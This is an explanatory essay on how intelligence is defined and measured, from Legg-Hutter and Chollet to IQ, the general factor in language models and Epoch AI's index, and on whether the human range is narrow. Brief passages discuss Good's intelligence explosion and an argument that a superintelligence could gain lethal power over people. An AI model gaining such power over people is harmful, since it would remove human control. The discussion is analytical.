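# The limits of intelligence, and how far AI minds may differ from human ones

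## What intelligence and human level mean in this debate

Researchers in computer science, philosophy and psychology study the limits of intelligence. They ask how far intelligence can exceed the human level, and so how capable a machine could become. They also ask whether a machine above that level would think as people do, or whether its abilities, mistakes and motives would follow some other pattern. Both questions became practical once companies set out to build artificial intelligence (AI) that matches people at most mental work.

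People who use human beings as the template for all minds make assumptions about both how intelligent AI can become and how much it can differ from humans. A forecaster who expects AI to improve until it matches a clever person and then stop is assuming that human intelligence is the upper limit. One who expects a very capable machine to crave status or lose patience, as an ambitious employee might, is assuming that it will have human motives and temperament. Either forecast could come true. Something about physics, or about training machines on human writing, may keep them close to people in level or in kind. But a forecaster needs an argument about machines to support that claim, and can't rely on familiarity with people.

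Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits to something without sufficient evidence that it has them, as when a user reads an apology from a chatbot and concludes that the chatbot feels sorry. Anthropocentrism means treating the human way of doing something as the only or the standard way. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives the example of octopus camouflage, which is complex and highly adaptable, but which people don't perceive as intelligent because it resembles nothing they do themselves. Anthropocentrism can therefore lead people to overlook abilities a machine has, while anthropomorphism leads them to credit it with traits it may lack.

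### Where the questions come from

Alan Turing, the British mathematician and computing pioneer, raised the first question in 1951. He reasoned that if a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than people, "and then where should we be?" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*).

His colleague I. J. Good built an argument on that worry in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026)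 ends its quotation from Good at that point. The longer quotation in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

Good's claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen is the step most open to doubt. Each improvement might be harder to find than the one before, so a machine that is better at design than every engineer could still make slow progress.

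The philosopher Aaron Sloman raised the second question, how far AI minds may differ from human ones, in 1984, when he described a space of possible minds that includes human minds as one part. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, warned against forecasting AI by picturing a human mind inside the machine. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced both questions to a wide audience.

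### Three definitions of intelligence

The most widely quoted definition of intelligence comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) compares ten definitions by psychologists. Nearly all of them treat intelligence as a property of an individual dealing with its surroundings, and link it to success at some goal. Because the psychologists stressed learning and adaptation, the surroundings must also contain things the individual could not have known in advance. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that perceives and acts. In this sense, a dog that can feed itself in a forest, a farmyard and a city is more intelligent than one that can do so only in the farmyard.

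The definition lists no faculties. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and planning, and they allow that other capacities, including some that humans lack, could have the same effect. Legg told The World of Intelligence (2005) that human intelligence is a specific case of a more global concept. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes the definition as one of the closest things researchers have to a consensus. In their companion survey, *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter concede that it is hard to call any one definition objectively correct. Below, "intelligence" without a qualifier means the broad capacity to achieve goals in many environments by using information.

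Legg and Hutter then turned the sentence into a formula, now known as the Legg-Hutter score:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V(\pi, \mu)$$

- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's intelligence, a single number.
- π is the agent, treated as a rule that takes everything it has observed and done so far and returns its next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and returns the next observation and a reward.
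- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of description.
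- Σ is the instruction to add up the weighted results over every environment in E.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples of an environment, someone tosses two coins, the agent guesses how many heads will come up, and a correct guess earns a reward. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count will notice and change its guess, and over many rounds it will collect more reward than an agent that doesn't.

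The weights make simple environments count far more than complex ones. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10. A fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the justification for the formula.

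Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from it "is not straightforward". The measure is mainly useful in theory, as a way to place a random guesser, a dog, a person and AIXI on one scale. AIXI is the idealised agent with the highest possible score, and no computer can run it.

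Chollet argues that tests of skill are a poor measure of intelligence, because engineers can make a machine skilled at a task by building in their own knowledge of it or by giving the machine enormous amounts of practice, and neither makes it any better at the next task. His example from 2019 is OpenAI Five, which had practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years. It beat top human players in a restricted version of the game with 16 characters instead of more than 100, but when OpenAI opened it to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a stated range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from anything it has met. If two people with the same background learn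 an unfamiliar card game, and one plays well after three evenings while the other needs thirty, the first is by this measure more intelligent at tasks of that sort.

### How the definitions rank the same systems

All three definitions rank a six-year-old who has just learned chess and picks up most things quickly above Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Equating intelligence with playing chess well would reverse that order. The definitions favor the child for different reasons. Deep Blue achieves nothing outside chess, so it fails the test of many environments. In the formula, chess is one fairly complex environment with a tiny weight, and Legg and Hutter argue that Deep Blue would score below even a very basic learner, a program that keeps a table of which actions have worked. For Chollet, Deep Blue acquired no skill itself, because its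 engineers acquired the skill and wrote it into the program.

The definitions rank the child and the program differently once the program gets broader. Suppose engineers add fixed routines for ten thousand other games and office tasks, far more than the child can manage, but the program still can't learn anything new. The program now leads by a count of the goals each can achieve today. The child stays ahead by Chollet's measure, because the engineers supplied the program's new skills just as they supplied its chess. The Legg-Hutter score probably favours the child too, since it gives most weight to simple environments and the child would adapt to many that the program would not, but no one could calculate the score to check.

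Legg and Hutter nearly agree with Chollet about learning. Considering whether a child is as intelligent as an adult, they say that solving a hard problem immediately depends on experience, while intelligence lies in adapting as fast as the problem allows. They and Chollet disagree mainly about how to measure intelligence. Legg and Hutter's formula does not discount built-in knowledge, and it covers every environment a computer could describe. Chollet thinks a measure needs a definite range of tasks, and that the tasks people care about are the only range anyone can currently assess. "An anthropocentric frame of reference is not only legitimate, it is necessary," he writes. He is referring to measurement, and sees no reason in principle to treat human efficiency as an upper bound. He accepts that engineers may one day build systems that exceed it.

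### What a large language model is

Most current AI assistants run on a large language model, a neural network (a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers) trained on text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network predicts each next word or fragment of a word in passages from an enormous collection of writing. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right continuation more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of document, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers then shape it into an assistant or an agent in later stages, together called post-training. They train it on examples of good answers, reward the answers that human or automated judges prefer, and let it practise on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and programming.

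When a system is built this way, it is unclear whether to score the training procedure or the model it produces. In Chollet's scheme, the "intelligent system" is the training procedure, and the finished network is only a "skill program" that the procedure has produced. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, similarly argues that AIXI should be compared with a model's architecture and training algorithm, because AIXI is a learning algorithm and a trained model is the product of one. By that standard, today's procedures learn very slowly, since they consume far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. But the finished model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in the user's message. People who disagree about whether a language model learns quickly may therefore be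 judging different parts of the same system.

### Why an IQ of 10,000 means nothing

The usual numerical measure of intelligence is the intelligence quotient, or IQ. It was originally a quotient that the psychologist William Stern calculated by dividing a child's mental age by the child's actual age. Multiplied by 100, this gave a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old an IQ of 120. Testers now compare a person's result with those of a large sample of people of about the same age and convert its place in that sample to a scale on which the average is 100 and, in most tests, the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is 15. About two-thirds of people fall between 85 and 115, and about 2 in 100 score above 130.

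An IQ score is therefore a rank within one species, expressed as a number. It does not measure an amount of intelligence, so a person at 160 does not have twice as much as a person at 80. An IQ of 10,000 would lie 660 standard deviations above the average. On the same bell curve, the highest scorer among eight billion people would get roughly 195, and a higher score could not mean outranking more people. Legg and Hutter rejected IQ as a model for their own measure because some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and because the comparison group would change with every advance in technology. The *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) uses an "IQ" scale that runs from rats at 10 to Einstein at 200, but with a warning in capitals that IQ does not work that way.

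Ordinary IQ tests are useful for people because those who do well on the puzzles tend to be good at other mental work. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that language models already score above the human average on these tests, but that this does not establish human-level general intelligence, because the link between the puzzles and other mental abilities is supported only in humans.

### Human level and superintelligence

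"Human level" also has no clear meaning unless it refers to performance equal to that of a stated group of people. The median adult can't read a chest X-ray or translate a contract into Finnish, but a specialist can, so a machine might be far better than the median adult at either task and still worse than a specialist.

Genewein and colleagues choose two such groups. They use artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system that performs about as well as the median individual on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to exceed what large, well-coordinated groups of experts can do across virtually all domains of human activity. A program such as AlphaGo, which is superhuman only at the board game Go, doesn't qualify. They suggest picturing tens of thousands of experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and a machine that reliably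 beats them in perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the technology to a fixed date because people become more capable as their tools improve, and experts with no limit on their tools could build a superintelligence first and let it solve the problem.

That standard is higher than the older ones. Good compared his machine with the cleverest individual, and Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, without mentioning organised groups. A system that matched human experts at everything without surpassing them at anything would fall between the two DeepMind levels, and Genewein and colleagues grant that it would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. Two forecasters who expect the same progress in AI may therefore give different dates for superintelligence because they define it differently.

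Even an AI at the lower level would differ from a typical person. Current systems already exceed people at many tasks, so Genewein and colleagues expect the first one to reach the median on all tasks to be well above it on many. They also doubt that AI would level off around human level, though they commit to this only for large groups of AI systems working together. The qualification matters because a million cooperating copies of a median-level system might outperform any human team even if no copy were cleverer than the median person.

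## Whether intelligence can be measured on one scale

The terms "human level" and "superintelligence" imply that minds can be ordered from less to more intelligent. The claims that people occupy a narrow range of intelligence and that intelligence has a ceiling depend on the same assumption, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the linear model. In the version common in writing about AI, machines begin as "narrow" systems that do one thing well, broaden until they match the general intelligence of a person, and then surpass it. Good's intelligence explosion fits the model and may depend on it, since intelligence can be plotted as growing exponentially only if it is measured as a single quantity.

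### The case against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that intelligence is a single quantity. They accept the broad definition of intelligence, on which a mind can pursue many goals in many environments, and do well in some and badly in others. To get one number from this, someone has to list the tasks, decide how much each one counts, and combine the results. They argue that no list or set of weights is the correct one. If one scheme gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another that is about as plausible will give it a very different figure. Their argument also applies to the Legg-Hutter score, because weighting environments by their simplicity is a choice too.

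Using people as the standard doesn't help. Apes presumably have general intelligence even though they are bad at spelling, and people fail at almost everything in the deep sea. A language model also fails if its server is in the desert with no power supply, and it would be unfair to conclude much from that. The two philosophers do accept some comparisons, and grant that a chess program is narrower than a person by almost any plausible measure.

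A small invented example shows where the trouble lies. Two AI systems take three tests, each marked out of 100:

| Task | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 95 | 70 |
| Reading floor plans | 40 | 80 |
| Running a week-long office project | 60 | 65 |

With equal weights, B wins by about 72 to 65. A mathematics institute might reasonably give theorems 60% of the weight and the other tasks 20% each, in which case A wins by 77 to 71. If the other two tasks share the remaining weight equally, A wins when theorems carry more than about 47% of the total. Nothing about the two systems makes 46% a better choice than 48%.

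Now suppose that A's developers raise its floor-plan score to 85 and its office score to 70. A is ahead on all three tasks, and no choice of weights can put B back in front. The difference between the totals is

$$\sum_i w_i\,(a_i - b_i)$$

where *w* is the weight of a task and *a* and *b* are the two scores. Every bracket is positive, so the sum is positive too, as long as no weight is negative and at least one is above zero. The weights still determine the size of A's lead, which could be anything from 5 points to 25.

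Only some pairs of minds therefore have a definite order. Bostrom's superintelligence and a human being are one such pair. His definition doesn't need weights, except for the few domains that "virtually all domains" leaves out.

### Savant systems and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that AI development will produce such a clear ordering. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's forthcoming paper "The Global Brain Argument", which describes AI "savant systems" that exceed people in some areas and fall well short in others. Schneider counts chatbots such as ChatGPT among them. To perform like a normal human on ordinary tasks, such a system would have to lose some skills as well as fix its weaknesses. Schneider warns that people who wait for humanlike AI as a sign that superintelligence is near may be caught off guard, because AI may never go through a humanlike stage.

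The word "savant" comes from savant syndrome, the combination of a disability with an extraordinary skill, and many autistic people object to the word as a stereotype. The two philosophers prefer "strange intelligence", which they contrast with the "familiar" kind that works like our own. A system can be outwardly familiar but inwardly strange if it behaves as a person would but does so by other means. They expect broadly capable AI to stay strange, with uneven or "jagged" abilities, because its architecture and origins differ so much from ours.

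If they are right, a bizarre mistake, such as a miscount or an image classifier's misreading of a doctored photo, is weak evidence that a system lacks intelligence. A brilliant result on one kind of test is equally weak evidence of ability elsewhere. But the argument depends on how loosely abilities are connected. The two philosophers themselves say that a single number loses a lot of information *to the extent that* the correlations between abilities are weak. Researchers have measured those correlations in people for more than a century.

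### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look quite different. He proposed a single underlying variable, the general factor or g. Researchers estimate it by looking for the weighted combination of test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. If ten tests had nothing to do with one another, the best combination would capture a tenth of the variance. In the simple case where *K* tests all correlate with one another to the same degree *r*, the share is

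$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

so ten tests with a correlation of 0.5 give 55%. In real test batteries the share is typically 40–60%, according to the review in Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Batteries that different psychologists built independently yield general factors that correlate above 0.95, and g predicts educational attainment and job performance.

Psychologists disagree about what causes the correlations between tests. Spearman proposed a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that the correlations would also appear if each test drew on many small processes and any two tests shared some of them. Others suggest that abilities strengthen one another in childhood, as when a better reader learns more history. If either of the last two explanations is right, the general factor would be a real statistical regularity but not a single thing in the head.

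Even if Thomson was right, a person's g score is still a useful summary, though it leaves about half of the variation in test scores unexplained. A pattern found in people may not hold in machines, so researchers have to test machines separately.

### The general factor in language models

AI developers compare their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. Correlations were almost as high between benchmarks from different categories (0.68), such as mathematics and coding, as between benchmarks from the same category (0.79).

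Most factor analyses of AI test scores find a single general factor behind much of the variance. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found that it accounted for 66% of the variance across 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Krakauer got 90%, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which covers only benchmarks created since 2023, gives the lowest figure, about half. Burnell and colleagues (2023) instead found three factors. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts to the choice of tests, and nobody has yet put together a set broad enough for AI.

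Most of these shares are higher than the human one, but that doesn't necessarily support the linear model, because the samples aren't comparable. If children aged four to eighteen were tested together, their scores in vocabulary, arithmetic and throwing a ball would all correlate strongly, because older children are better at all three. Release dates have a similar effect on language models, and Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank in a similar order on almost any benchmark.

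Krakauer corrected for this by subtracting the trend over release dates. The factor's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and every correlation stayed positive, so the factor doesn't only reflect progress over time. He also argues that the factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variance among models released in the year to March 2024, but 64% among those released since September 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. The second group contains four models, which is far too few to establish that the factor is weakening.

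His other evidence for specialisation is also weaker than it looks. After removing the general factor from five benchmarks, he finds that the remaining correlations are mostly negative, with a mean of −0.24. But when five tests contribute about equally to a factor, as these do, removing it makes the remaining correlations average about −0.25, whatever the models are like.

### Ability or only scale

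The general factor might still be a measure of model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed 19 reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard and found one dominant factor. Size, measured by the number of adjustable parameters, accounted for a little under half of the differences between models' scores on that factor. Correcting for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 openly available models on six benchmarks and also found a strong general factor. Models' scores on this factor rose with size more consistently than their raw scores did.

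It doesn't follow that the factor is only scale. Correcting for lung capacity would lower the correlation between swimmers' times at different distances, but that wouldn't make swimming ability an illusion, because lung capacity is part of what makes a good swimmer. Similarly, a larger network may do better on many tasks because its size gives it more ability, in which case correcting for size removes some of the ability we wanted to measure. The 0.48 that remains after the correction must also come from something other than size.

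Epoch AI asks whether the general factor in benchmark scores is "deep" or "contingent". If it is deep, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, and a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. If it is contingent, the abilities are separate, and developers work to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to test something unusual that no developer had trained for, and outsiders don't know what developers have trained for. Ilić and Gignac lean towards calling the factor achievement, meaning accumulated knowledge, rather than intelligence.

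There is some evidence of separate abilities. After accounting for the general factor, Hardy and colleagues found that tuning models to follow instructions specifically improved that ability and tended to go with worse results on a test of "soft" reasoning. They also recalculated the leaderboard from the general factor alone. The broad order stayed the same, but only one model from the original top 1% remained in the top 1%. A single scale seems good enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but poor for ranking the top models.

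### How Epoch's Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI uses these correlations to build its Capabilities Index, which condenses results on 41 benchmarks into one number per model. Benchmarks become useless when the best models score near 100%, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may never have taken the same test. Schools have a similar problem when pupils sit different exams, and the index borrows their solution, item response theory. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula:

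$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)}}$$

- C is the capability of model *m*, which is its value on the index.
- D is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, on the same scale.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. A model at 140 should get 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should get 59% and 72%. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by fitting them to the known scores. Models scored on both an old benchmark and a new one make it possible to place the two benchmarks on the same scale.

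The index's units are a convention. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius set the freezing and boiling points of water, so the scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The spacing between scores also depends on the choice of formula. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, on which equal steps need not be equal gains in intelligence. A straight line on the index therefore doesn't establish that ability is growing at a steady rate.

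More fundamentally, the formula makes every slope positive, so a model with a higher index has a higher expected score on *every* benchmark. If two models swap places from one test to the next, the swap can only count as noise under the formula. Epoch AI concedes that a single number is "over-simplified", and its data contain a pattern that the number does not capture. After the general factor, a second, much weaker factor separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. Claude models do well at tasks that require using a computer over many steps, and relatively badly at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI calls this factor "Claudiness" and takes it as mild evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic had concentrated on multi-step computer tasks.

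The index also compares models only with other models, and it would fit less well if people were included. Most people find ARC-AGI's visual puzzles easy but would have to guess on graduate-level science questions. Many language models have done well on the science questions and poorly on the puzzles, so no single value of C can reproduce both patterns.

### A test without human questions

One way to avoid choosing among human tasks is to derive a test from mathematics. *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that understanding data means compressing it. Someone who finds the rule behind a long string of digits can replace the string with the rule and predict the next digit. In the main test, language models had to write a formula that reproduces each of 100 short sequences of zeros and ones. A correct answer gets full weight if it gives a real rule,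 a tenth if it only lists the positions of the ones, and a hundredth if it copies the sequence. A further factor rewards compression, and the total score ranges from 0 to 1.

The highest-scoring language model, ChatGPT-4.5, scored 0.042, all of it from listing positions. Many newer models, including ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.000. The researchers' own method, which searches for short programs that generate a sequence, gets a perfect score of 1 by design. They conclude that language models remain far from general intelligence, let alone superintelligence.

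SuperARC provides an example of jaggedness. Epoch AI's index puts GPT-5 twenty points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while SuperARC gives Claude 3.5 a score of 0.033 and GPT-5 zero. But SuperARC's scoring is odd at the low end. A model that copies out every sequence earns nearly 0.01, so it outranks one that attempts a formula each time and gets it wrong, which earns nothing. Although the test doesn't use human questions, its scores still depend on human choices, since the researchers set the weights (1, 0.1 and 0.01) and restricted the test to binary sequences. Language models did considerably better on sequences of whole numbers, which the researchers attribute to memory.

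### Whether superintelligence needs a scale

In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer "No". The page accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would be lethal. They accept that intelligence is complicated and that progress can meet bottlenecks. But they argue that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and there is still an obvious gap between people and chimpanzees. A similar gap could open between AI and people.

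The reply succeeds against the objection that superintelligence presupposes a single scale, because a machine that beat people at every task would be ahead however the tasks were weighted, as system A was after its upgrade. A machine could also have power over people without beating them at everything, just as people control what happens to forests even though chimpanzees are better at finding their way through the canopy.

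But the chimpanzee comparison shows only that such a gap is possible. Whether there will be one between people and AI depends on what the AI is bad at. A savant system that designs excellent factories but loses track of any project after a week would still need people to run things. One that is bad at floor plans but excellent at breaking into computers could be dangerous long before it was better than people at most tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people will probably keep some strengths. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that and keep their conclusion, provided those strengths don't determine who is in control.

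Good's intelligence explosion also doesn't require a general scale. It requires machines that get better at designing machines, and researchers could track that one ability. But predicting an AI "a thousand times smarter" than a person requires a scale with meaningful units, and neither IQ nor Epoch's index has them.

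## The argument that the human range is narrow

Yudkowsky's best-known case for a large space above human intelligence starts from a drawing in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), which shows intelligence as a line. A mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein are all near the left end, with the two humans side by side, and the line continues far to the right. He contrasted this with the line he said most people picture, which runs only from the village idiot to Einstein because other people are the only minds they deal with socially.

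Readers often take a four-step argument from the drawing:

1. All humans share one brain design. Einstein and the least able person both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them amount to "engine tweaks".
2. The gap in design between a chimpanzee and a human is far larger than the gap between any two humans.
3. On an absolute scale, then, the least able person and Einstein are neighbours.
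4. AI development will therefore cross the gap between them quickly.

The first three steps are about distance, and the fourth is about speed, which Yudkowsky doesn't mention in the essay. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander spelled out the fourth step in 2017 in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, on Slate Star Codex. He wrote that if AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might reach an average person's level on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's on 2 January.

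A short distance is not enough to support that conclusion. Two villages on opposite sides of a gorge can be 300 metres apart but half a day's walk from each other.

### What the line measures

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky put the disagreement down to culture. He had grown up on science fiction about planet-sized brains, and Einstein doesn't stand out next to one of those. He admits that this is generalising from fiction. The line in the drawing also has no units, so the two men may have been measuring different things.

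Anna Salamon made this point in the comments on Overcoming Bias, the blog where the essay first appeared. One could place minds on the line by how much design effort they take to build, or by how much they can accomplish. She thought the chimpanzee was obviously much further from people than people are from one another in design effort, because evolution took immensely longer to produce that difference. She found this less obvious for accomplishment, especially if one subtracts accomplishments instead of comparing their logarithms.

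Yudkowsky accepted the distinction, though he doubted that the two scales would diverge as much as his critics thought. He replied that anyone who measures minds by how many times they have invented general relativity can make the gap between Einstein and everyone else as large as they like. Accomplishments also depend on circumstances. If one copy of Einstein spends his life in an asylum while another does physics, their accomplishments will be very different even though their abilities are the same. Yudkowsky wanted the line to represent whatever in a mind produces accomplishments.

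He also imagined a virus that kills so many high-IQ people that the whole IQ distribution moves down by one standard deviation. He argued that the next generation would still have physicists, including some people who would have managed a McDonald's in our world. Teachers would have treated them as bright from an early age and trained them accordingly. This is a good reason not to infer ability from job titles, since societies assign jobs partly by how people rank against each other. But it doesn't show how good the new physicists would be, and they might need a century to do what the old ones did in a decade.

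Some of the support for the first two steps is also weaker than it looks. Another commenter on Overcoming Bias noted that mice have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum too, so sharing these parts doesn't show that two minds are close in intelligence. Yudkowsky's remark that a chimpanzee couldn't tell Einstein from the village idiot doesn't establish much either, because an observer can miss a large difference in ability. Someone who has never played chess can't tell a club player from the world champion, even though the champion would win nearly every game between them.

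The evolutionary evidence is better. The human and chimpanzee lines split six or seven million years ago, while the differences among living people are variations within one young species. People are therefore similar in design. Whether they are also similar in ability is a separate question, which researchers have tried to answer by measurement.

### Wechsler's ratios

We can say that one person has twice as much of something as another only if we measure it on a ratio scale, which has equal units and a true zero, as kilograms and seconds do. The psychologist David Wechsler, who later devised the intelligence tests that bear his name, used such scales in *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935) to study how far the least and most able people differ. According to a review of the same title, he began by granting that the range seems "well nigh limitless" when we compare an Einstein with an average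 man. His method was to rank a thousand people from highest to lowest and divide the second person's measurement by the 999th person's. For height, the ratio was 1.28.

The essayist Gwern Branwen, who has written about the book, reports that the figure is surprisingly often about two to three for human capacities with a true ratio scale. He takes this as evidence that the human range is narrow, since it could have been much wider. He says he has not yet seen a quantitative explanation of why the figure is two or three rather than ten or a hundred.

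Those ratios give a rough estimate of how far the best person in the world is above average. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest and lowest scorers in a group of a thousand are each about three standard deviations from the average. A standard deviation must then be a ninth of the average if the highest scorer gets twice the lowest score, or a sixth if the ratio is three. The highest scorer among eight billion people would be a little over six standard deviations above average, and so would score only about 1.7 to 2.1 times the average.

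Wechsler's method is hard to apply to Einstein because it counts only the middle 998 of every thousand people. That range would normally leave out both Einstein and the least able person, the two people in Yudkowsky's drawing. Leaving out the extremes makes a large difference. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, says in *The range of human intelligence* that human heights can differ by a factor of about four when the rarest cases are included, compared with Wechsler's figure of 1.28.

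The other problem is that intelligence has no agreed ratio scale, and IQ is only a rank. Wechsler thought of intelligence as a capacity, a word he traced to the idea of volume, as in lung capacity. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer disagrees with treating it this way in *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, published by Genetics and Human Agency. A few parts of mental tests have natural units, such as the number of words a person knows or the number of digits they can repeat back. Someone who can repeat ten digits has twice the span of someone who can repeat five, but we have no way to check whether this makes them twice as intelligent or 5% more intelligent, or whether the question makes sense.

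### Unequal output among professionals

The range looks much wider when researchers count finished work. Output in many professions is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people produce far more than a bell curve would predict. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study in which the physicist William Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones, who were also the most numerous. Programmers supposedly differ by a factor of ten as well, though people dispute that figure. In one year of the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics exam for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100.

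These people had passed several rounds of selection to join a research laboratory, so the range in the whole population must be wider. AI Impacts concludes that, on the tasks people care about, the human range seems large relative to the range of performance below it.

The evidence is thin, though. A Putnam score of zero reflects the difficulty of the easiest question more than the ability of the entrant, who may be an excellent mathematician by ordinary standards. Laboratory output depends on equipment, assistants, ambition and the luck of picking a problem that works out. AI Impacts itself says it's unclear how common such differences are, or how much they come from general ability rather than learning or personality.

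People differ by a factor of two or three on simple measurements and by a factor of ten or more in finished work, and the same group of people can show both differences.

### A task with fifty steps

Suppose that a project consists of 50 steps, every one of which has to succeed, and that a failure at one step doesn't affect the others. A person who gets each step right with probability *p* finishes *n* steps with probability

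$$p^{\,n}$$

One person gets 99% of steps right and another gets 90%. Watching them do a single step, an observer would need some time to notice any difference. Their chances of finishing are very different:

| Steps in the task | 99% per step | 90% per step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 1.1 |
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 2.6 |
| 50 | 60.5% | 0.5% | 117 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.003% | about 14,000 |

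On a 50-step project, the first person needs fewer than two attempts on average, while the second needs 194. If each attempt takes a month, the second person would take about 16 years to finish one project. Over a 40-year career, the first person would finish about 290 projects and the second two or three. A historian who counted only finished projects would call the first person a genius and might overlook the second.

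In this example Yudkowsky and Hofstadter are both right, because the two people being compared differ little in reliability per step but enormously in output. The example also explains how Wechsler's ratios could be modest while Shockley's were large. Repeating a string of digits or lifting a weight is closer to a single step, while a scientific paper takes many.

Someone could fairly object that 90% and 99% aren't close, because the person at 90% makes ten times as many mistakes. The person at 99% has only 1.1 times as many successes, though, and neither measure is the correct one. This is the same problem as the missing units on Yudkowsky's line. Part of the disagreement over whether Einstein is close to the rest of us is about whether to count successes, errors or finished work, and no fact about brains will settle that part.

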